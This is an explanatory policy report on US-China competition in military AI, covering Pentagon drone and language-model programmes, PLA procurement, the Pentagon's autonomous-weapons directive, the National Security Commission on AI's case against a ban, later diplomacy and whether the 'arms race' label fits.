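# US-China military AI competition and the "AI arms race" framing

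## What are the United States and China competing over, and where did the talk of a race come from?

The United States and China are both bringing artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and each plans with the other in mind. The Pentagon (the US defence department, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025) wants huge numbers of cheap drones and language models available at every desk. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army or PLA, want software that finds American ships and submarines and helps officers decide faster. Officials, company executives and critics often call this an AI arms race, a phrase AI researchers used as a warning in 2015.

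Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it has nothing to do with weapons. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's defence business as saying that most military work is unclassified and routine, such as personnel files, logistics and contracts.

### From decision support to autonomous weapons

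Closer to the fighting, decision-support software sifts information and presents options to commanders. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used machine learning to review drone footage analysts had no time to watch. According to a 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the software picks out possible targets and people decide what to do about them. ARI also notes press reports that Maven, using Anthropic's language model Claude, helped produce targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

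A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate so that a few people can direct many machines. One PLA unit asked suppliers for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). In cyber operations, AI models look for software flaws, which their users can patch or exploit. In the summer of 2026, the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to find flaws to patch, and was testing it for exploiting flaws in well-protected foreign networks, according to the news report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

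An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. One long-standing example is the Phalanx gun on US warships, which can shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor approving each burst. ARI also counts as autonomous weapons the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and the Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. These systems follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace, whereas a machine-learning system learns its rules from data and can fail without warning when conditions change. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany.

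That makes it harder to check that a system does what it should. The Pentagon calls this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and it takes place both before and after a system enters service.

### What the United States is building

The current American push began with a programme called Replicator. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems within two years. Attritable systems are cheap enough that, as a speaker at a Brookings (2025) event put it, nobody has to worry too much about getting all of them back. Hicks presented the programme as a response to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), saying, "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

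Replicator seems to have fielded hundreds of drones rather than the thousands planned, according to The Washington Times (2025), though the exact number is secret. Members of Congress had criticised its stalled progress, and the programme lacked steady funding and a permanent home, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and then requested a budget more than two hundred times larger for the group.

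The Pentagon has continued to reorganise since. In July 2026 it put all its unmanned systems under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary, according to the department's own announcement, carried by Seapower Magazine as *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet, but a one-year team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), set 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, though the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth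 could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

Hegseth spoke in October of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in the years to come, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Firm orders are smaller. After the second round of its Drone Dominance competition, in September, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. A human pilot steers many small attack drones by video all the way to the target, so none of these totals is a count of autonomous weapons.

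Language models have spread faster than drones. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok in August 2026. The launch was so abrupt that a senior army official and colleagues wondered whether hackers had put the pop-up on their screens, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Officials said at a conference that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million people had used the portal by September 2026, and that about half a million were using it more or less daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

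That portal handles unclassified work. For secret and top-secret networks, the Pentagon signed agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Anthropic was not among them, although it had been the first of the portal companies to get a model onto classified systems. It had asked the Pentagon to agree not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries, and in August a judge ruled that the department had acted unlawfully. OpenAI's chief executive said the terms of its classified deal require "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds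 Anthropic’s* (2026).

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Those contract terms add to an older rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances. People often mistake it for a ban on autonomous weapons or a requirement that a human approve every shot. A commander who sends a weapon into a particular stretch of sea, knowing what it will attack there, could meet the directive's standard without choosing the individual ship.

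The directive also requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from this approval process, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the then-new Replicator programme to put this process under time pressure. The directive's 2023 text appears to remain in force, since Vincent's account of the November memo mentions no change to it. But the directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adoption at "wartime speed". ARI wants a statutory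 minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for time-critical defence and for cases where a commander obtains a waiver.

### What China is building

Chinese military writers describe modernisation in three stages: mechanisation (vehicles and machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and now "intelligentisation", which means building AI and related technologies into the way the force fights. PLA doctrine holds that information decides wars, so it aims to paralyse an opponent by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that hold its forces together. AI is supposed to find those weak points quickly. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Some in the PLA see intelligentisation as a chance to overtake competitors. Lieutenant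 General Liu Guozhi called it a "rare opportunity" to do so, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of what outsiders know about PLA purchases comes from CSET's researchers.

Probasco and colleagues relied mainly on procurement notices, collecting more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The targeting requests mostly concern finding, identifying and tracking things, especially ships, submarines and satellites. Others ask for deepfake generators, deepfake detectors and software to forecast political unrest from news and social media. The PLA seems to be trying out many uses of AI. Budgets are small, deadlines are short, often three to six months, and the researchers saw no request for a major weapon system.

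Later notices involve commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a command system, built on the leading Chinese model DeepSeek, for groups of unmanned vehicles. Another request, from a unit in Anhui province in March 2025, was for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that named DeepSeek's models. The suppliers are often civilian. A 2025 CSET study, summarised in Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*, found that 1,560 organisations had won AI-related PLA contracts, of which only 338 had won more than one.

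Hardly anyone outside China knows how much of this is in service. A request shows that a unit wanted something, not that it was delivered or that it worked. The PLA has since taken the notices offline and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the translations or the selection. The totals also don't show a trend. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but the 9,000 are requests, span two years, and rest on a definition broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms. According to their report in BusinessWorld, Reuters journalists who reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and tenders could not establish whether all the products had been built, and the extent of deployment is a state secret. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes autonomous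 combat aircraft and underwater drones that China displayed at a parade in September 2025, but the display reveals little about what they can do.

So any comparison is lopsided. Replicator's shortfall became public because reporters and members of Congress investigated, but a Chinese programme could miss its target by as much without anyone abroad finding out.

Despite that gap in the evidence, the two countries are clearly planning in response to each other. American submarines are hard to detect, so the PLA wants AI that can pick them out of sonar data, and Probasco and colleagues in turn advise Washington to invest in deception and counter-sensing. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes the definition from a 1978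 article by Robert Jervis and thinks "security dilemma" fits military AI better than "arms race" does.

### The gap in models and chips

American experts cited in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* estimate that China is perhaps six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced AI models. China is probably years behind in making the advanced chips that such models run on. The Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese developers had narrowed the model gap during 2024, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

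The two gaps are connected, which is why chip exports have become a military question. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. But McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware, including one from a PLA laboratory in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which fall under US export controls. These requests are good evidence of demand, but the two researchers concede that they don't show how much the PLA depends on such chips, and many other notices insist on Chinese technology. Their indirect argument seems stronger: the PLA uses models from China's commercial laboratories, and many of those models were trained on American-designed chips, so limits on the laboratories would also affect the military.

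A six-month lead in commercial models gives a country a military advantage only if its armed forces adopt new models quickly. A Pentagon official boasted of integrating a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, and there is no comparable public figure for the PLA. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, which urges the United States to move faster, cautions that the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

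### Where "AI arms race" came from

In 2015, prominent researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter warning about autonomous weapons. They wrote that humanity had to choose between starting "a global AI arms race" and preventing one, and that a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. They worried that autonomous weapons would be cheap because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare materials. Once the great powers mass-produced them, the letter warned, they would also reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

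The phrase "AI arms race" at first referred to weapons, but within a few years people were using it for AI in general, in large part because of China's national AI plan of July 2017. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of leading the world in it by 2030. Most of the text concerns research and industry, but it also calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. People in Washington who thought the United States was falling behind often cited the plan as evidence.

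Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". Scharre, who collected these quotations, notes that Griffin was calling for more investment at the time, so the remark was more a complaint than a reassurance. By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, was warning about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

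Roper and the letter's signatories could agree on nearly every factual point: the technology matters, rivals will copy each other, and whoever holds back may lose out. They disagree about whether the race can still be stopped. People who think it can be stopped see the race as a reason for a treaty, while those who think it has already begun see it as a reason to hurry. The disagreement has continued since. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, advised the United States to reject the kind of ban that the signatories had asked for. When more than 1,300 AI workers called in 2026 for slower development, people inside the Trump administration answered with "What about China?", and a former senior official said that shutting off the National Security Agency's use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Elon Musk, who signed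 the 2015 letter, now co-directs a Pentagon project on the future of warfare, which Hegseth announced on the same day as the new drone command.

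## Why did the National Security Commission on AI oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons?

The Commission opposed a ban mainly because its members expected the United States to obey one while Russia and China ignored it. They also doubted that states could agree on what to ban or check whether others were complying. The argument takes up about one page of the Commission's report, which is more than 700 pages long and mostly about how the United States could adopt AI faster.

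### The commissioners and their report

Congress asked the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) how to advance AI for American security and defence. The preface to its *Final Report* lists the topics Congress set, including keeping a technological advantage as well as the ethics and risks of military use. Congress and the executive branch nominated the fifteen members, who all agreed to the final text.

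None of the commission's members came from a humanitarian or arms control organisation. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google, and the vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy defence secretary. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore held senior posts at Microsoft and Google. Other members came from universities, NASA, Pentagon procurement and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the US intelligence agencies.

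In the *Final Report*, published in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that within a decade China could overtake the United States in AI and American forces could lose their technical edge. They wanted the Pentagon to reach "military AI readiness" by 2025, with shared computing infrastructure, staff who understood the technology, faster purchasing, new plans for fighting with AI, and the retirement of older systems unsuited to AI. They also wanted Congress to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

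### What Chapter 4 argues

The fourth chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, sets out four judgments. The first is that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons are properly designed and tested and a human authorises their use. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. The Commission thought AI could help attackers distinguish civilians from combatants, and cited a study that attributed about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan to mistaken identification. Commanders would remain responsible for weighing civilian harm against military gain.

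The commissioners opposed requiring a human to approve every step of an attack. They argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, a machine can carry out the rest while that person stays accountable. The machine should check back more often in a city, where conditions change quickly, than under water or in space. They thought requiring approval at every step might push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

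The commission trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures, including legal reviews and Directive 3000.09, to keep American systems safe and lawful. It found little evidence that Russia or China had anything as rigorous, since neither had published an equivalent of the directive. It also pointed to the Blowfish A3, an armed Chinese helicopter drone that its maker advertised as capable of autonomous strikes.

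The final judgment is that the United States should not support a global ban, and the Commission gave three reasons for it:

- **Definition.** States had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing what they were. The Commission doubted that anyone could write a definition that was clear and still left existing American weapons alone.
- **Verification.** To confirm that a weapon was not autonomous, foreign inspectors would need access to its code at short notice. States would refuse, because showing the code would expose the weapon's weaknesses.
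- **Compliance.** Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey international law. If American allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would also find it harder to fight together.

### What the Commission left open

The Commission rejected a general ban but accepted that states might one day regulate particular technologies if they could verify compliance. It also thought the unchecked spread of autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident, and made five recommendations to reduce that danger.

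The commission recommended that the United States declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. It also recommended that the United States discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia in an existing forum and set up a similar one with China. Finally, it called on the United States to agree with its allies on standards for testing and using autonomous weapons, research ways to stop them from spreading to terrorists, and develop ways to verify future treaties.

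The Commission suggested an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave when they meet, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating a conflict in certain situations without human approval. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that tripwires, human control of nuclear decisions and talks with Moscow and Beijing had come up at a November 2020 meeting between Commission representatives and arms control experts.

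Klare, who writes on defence for the Arms Control Association, still criticised the draft report as having "a distinct Cold War character", with AI replacing nuclear missiles as the technology that would decide future conflicts. He also contrasted the Commission's confidence about the laws of war with the view of human rights and arms control groups, who do not trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with those laws.

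Human Rights Watch has made that case since 2012. It argues that machines cannot make the judgments the law requires, that delegating killing to them offends human dignity, and that nobody may be answerable when they go wrong. The Commission's reply on accountability seems incomplete. It says in an endnote to the chapter that the commander is clearly accountable when a properly tested weapon carries out the commander's intent. Human Rights Watch worries about a weapon doing something that no one intended or could have foreseen. For that case, the Commission says only that states must design, test and use their weapons properly and have rules that make individuals accountable.

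### Can states define an autonomous weapon?

The argument about definitions looks weakest of the three, because the Pentagon has used a working definition since 2012 and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar one.

Deciding which of these weapons to prohibit is harder. A ban on all of them would cover the Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries that American forces rely on. At the other extreme, China proposed in a 2022 paper to the UN talks to prohibit only weapons that, among other things, no human can stop once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. So governments disagree about definitions largely because they want to keep different weapons.

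In May 2021, two months after the Commission reported, the Red Cross recommended banning only autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Others would stay legal, with limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate, and a human would have to be able to step in. A gun that shoots down missiles could stay in service under these rules. The Commission argued against a blanket prohibition, and its objection about existing American weapons has much less force against a proposal like this.

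### Can anyone verify a ban?

Verification is a more serious problem. The same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software, and its owner can change the software overnight. Many attack drones in Ukraine now carry software that completes the final approach after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. An investigator examining the wreckage might not be able to tell whether the pilot or the software chose the target.

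Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for a treaty, would instead focus on small, cheap weapons that hunt people, which concern him most. Because they need no operators, a small group could release thousands, and he regards them as potential weapons of mass destruction. A treaty could target their bulk manufacture and sale, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to track certain chemicals. Factories and large orders are easier to find than code. But ordinary drone factories could make most of the parts, so this approach would probably catch large programmes and miss conversions of existing drones.

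Treaties without inspections have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The 1997 landmine treaty has no routine inspections either, yet production and trade fell sharply, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the landmine treaty as proof that stigma works. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear a Russian invasion. The Commission predicted something close to this for law-abiding countries facing a rival that does not follow the same rules.

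The Commission thought verification might become possible. It suggested that weapons could keep tamper-proof records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. Inspectors would not need to see the code, but someone would still have to show that the records were complete.

### Would Russia and China keep their word?

The Commission's argument about empty promises is in tension with its advice on nuclear weapons. It recommended seeking pledges from Russia and China to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, though it admitted that nobody could verify them. It thought the pledges would still help, because a country that believes its rivals are keeping that control has less reason to automate its own decisions.

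Opposing a ban on autonomous weapons is compatible with supporting a promise not to let computers launch nuclear weapons if states would be more tempted to break the ban, and they probably would be. No government gains much from letting a computer start a nuclear war, so the nuclear promise mostly commits states to what they would want to do anyway. But a drone that keeps fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link is useful every day of a conventional war, so a state that gave up autonomous weapons would be at a real disadvantage if the other side cheated.

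That supports the Commission's caution, though it applies to every army under pressure, including the American one. The Commission relied on US procedures to keep American weapons lawful, but those procedures depend on the people in charge. In February 2025, for example, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

### Commercial interests and Schmidt's later work

Critics also objected that several commissioners worked for companies that stood to profit from their advice. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded a shared cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Executives from all four companies, including the head of Amazon's cloud business, had sat on the Commission. CNBC reported the same year that Schmidt and his investment firms had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. It did not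 find that he had broken any ethics rules, but the public could not see the members' financial disclosures.

The commissioners named transparency as one of their two guiding principles, and the *Final Report* mentions five public plenary sessions and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. Some of this openness was involuntary, because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued for access, and a federal court ruled in 2019 and 2020 that the Commission had to follow the laws on public records and open meetings.

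These interests are a good reason to scrutinize the advice to spend more on AI and cloud computing. They explain less about the rejection of a ban, since these four companies mainly sold computing and software, and the Obama and first Trump administrations had also opposed a ban. Who made the arguments about definitions and inspections also has no bearing on whether those arguments are sound.

Schmidt's interest in weapons later became more direct when he founded a drone company, known at different times as White Stork and Swift Beat. In July 2025, the company agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones. He has argued that cheap drones are replacing tanks and artillery and that the United States should learn from Ukraine.

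But in March 2025 he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued against a crash American programme to build AI far smarter than humans and use it to dominate other countries. They said rivals would see such a programme as a threat to their survival and sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

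The paper also advises the United States to secure its own supply of chips and drones, so Schmidt had not turned against military AI. In 2021 his Commission wanted the country to win the competition, but by 2025 he was warning that trying to win outright could provoke an attack. He still put little faith in promises. The standoff would depend on each side's ability to spy on and disable the other's projects, so neither would have to trust a signed agreement.

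### Diplomacy since the report

The Commission's nuclear recommendation has fared best. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. The statement came with no means of verification, as the Commission had expected, but in it China affirmed a position that its representatives had hesitated to state at unofficial talks before 2021.

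Broader agreements have been less successful. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, but China has not. At a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding statement of principles, but the United States and China did not.

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have repeatedly called for action on autonomous weapons. The first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a resolution that a General Assembly committee approved by 156 votes to 5.

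The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) pushed for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Belgium's presence among the seven is a sign that opinion has moved, since the Commission noted in 2021 that no US treaty ally supported a ban.

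The CCW works by consensus, so one country can stop the rest. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold also holds Washington responsible. After an all-night session, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on the text until 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

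The Commission expected Russia to sign a treaty and cheat. Russia has instead refused even to start negotiating one, which also fits the Commission's pessimism about the country. Supporters of a ban could still write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. It would probably not include the United States, Russia or China, which would leave open the Commission's question of whether it helps to bind only willing countries.

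### The Trump-Xi agreements of 2026

The talks with China that the Commission wanted have begun, though in an unexpected form. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

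The Commission had in mind a forum that included military officials and dealt with weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the new channel, whose best-known purpose is to handle serious AI incidents of any kind. At the same summit, the two governments agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commission had also wanted the two countries to discuss testing, but of weapons.

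Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His third wording was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations are from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

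Bessent's versions of the understanding differ in how much they would restrict. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would prohibit a Phalanx gun from firing by itself. A rule that covers only the launch of major operations would prohibit almost nothing, because a general could order an invasion and then release thousands of drones that choose their own targets. Under that version, the understanding requires less than the Pentagon's own directive, which applies to individual weapons.

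China's account is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The article does not mention military use. It presents the point as Xi's view of what should happen, although it separately reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The language about human control was not new, because *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Xi making nearly the same remark at the White House in September.

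Bessent may still be right, since governments often leave things out of their summaries and Xi may have said more in the meeting. But in 2024 both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons, and this time only the American side has described one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has released a text or explained how the understanding would work. Neither has announced any means of verification. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

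## Is the competition really an arms race?

The competition is not an arms race by the strict definition. Scholars usually define an arms race as rivals increasing their military spending abnormally fast in reaction to each other, and American and Chinese spending have not both grown that fast. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would raise American spending fast enough to qualify, but Congress looks unlikely to grant it. The competition fits looser definitions better. Some critics care less about the definition than about what the phrase leads governments to do.

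### Roff: AI is not a weapon

Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published "The frame problem: The AI 'arms race' isn't one" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019. The title borrows the name of an old puzzle in AI research about how a machine can work out which facts matter when something changes.

Roff argues that AI is a component of other systems, most of them civilian, and not a weapon that a country can stockpile like missiles. Countries are competing to research, adopt and deploy AI across whole economies, and warfare is only one part of that competition. Roff wrote that describing all of it in military terms "risks the adoption of policies or regulations that could escalate rivalry ..." (quoted in Mecklin, 2019, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*).

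The point about components seems less decisive than the point about scope, because missile guidance is also a component and the Cold War rivals competed hard over it. But a phrase that covers chatbots, chip factories and attack drones can make ordinary industrial policy look like a matter of national survival.

Chris Demchak, a cyberspace scholar writing in the same issue, also denied that AI competition was in itself an arms race, but thought people should worry more about how China's rise in cyber technology could disrupt the global order.

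### Scharre's spending test

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, starts from a similar point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and expects its larger effect on national power to come through the civilian economy. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia.

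Armed forces do buy AI for military use, so Scharre then tests that part of the competition against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Wallace requires two or more countries to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their strength must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

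Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about interdependence and comparable strength, but he thinks military spending on AI is too low to call the competition an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons, so Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma.

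This step has a gap because Wallace's test concerns the growth of the whole military budget, while Scharre answers with AI's share of it. At 0.7 percent of the budget, AI spending could double in a year and add less than one percentage point to total growth. To add five points, it would have to reach about eight times its original size. The small share is therefore good evidence that AI was not driving up the American budget in 2020, but we cannot work out from it how fast AI spending or the whole budget was growing.

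### The test with current budgets

Anyone repeating the exercise now has better figures for autonomy, though not for AI. In its request for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the Pentagon made autonomy a separate budget category for the first time. It sought $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

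Most of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion budget is for drones. The headline of *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026) treats the entire sum as AI spending, but the article's own breakdown gives only $200 million to dedicated AI and automation technologies. The Pentagon probably spends more than that on military AI, since it also pays for AI inside programmes with other names. Counting that spending would be laborious. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes how widely the Pentagon scattered even the autonomy money.

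The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Comparing those two figures exaggerates the increase, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines unmanned efforts of all kinds, including procurement, training and maintenance. Compared with the previous year's $13.4 billion for autonomy, the request is roughly four times as large.

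Congress has not approved most of this money and probably won't. The Pentagon put only $1 billion of the group's funding in its regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). It left the other $53.6 billion to reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Such a bill was probably no longer an option after Democrats won the November midterms, according to McDougall's *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026). A draft bill summarised in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, of which an additional $3 billion is for the group.

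| Fiscal year | What the money is for | Amount | Total defence figure | Share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development | $5 billion | over $700 billion | about 0.7% | outside estimate |
| 2026 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | $1.01 trillion | 1.3% | request |
| 2027 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | $1.5 trillion | 3.6% | request |
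| 2027 | Drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | $1.07 trillion | 0.6% | Senate committee draft |

The rows cover different things, so they do not form a trend, but they suggest that Scharre's point about AI's small share still holds. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the whole $1.5 trillion request was 42 percent larger than the current budget. The extra money for autonomy would have accounted for about four of those 42 percentage points.

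The main change since 2021 is in total spending. A 42 percent rise would exceed Wallace's threshold at any plausible rate of inflation. MeriTalk reported that the 2026 request was already 13 percent above the 2025 budget, which is close to 10 percent after inflation.

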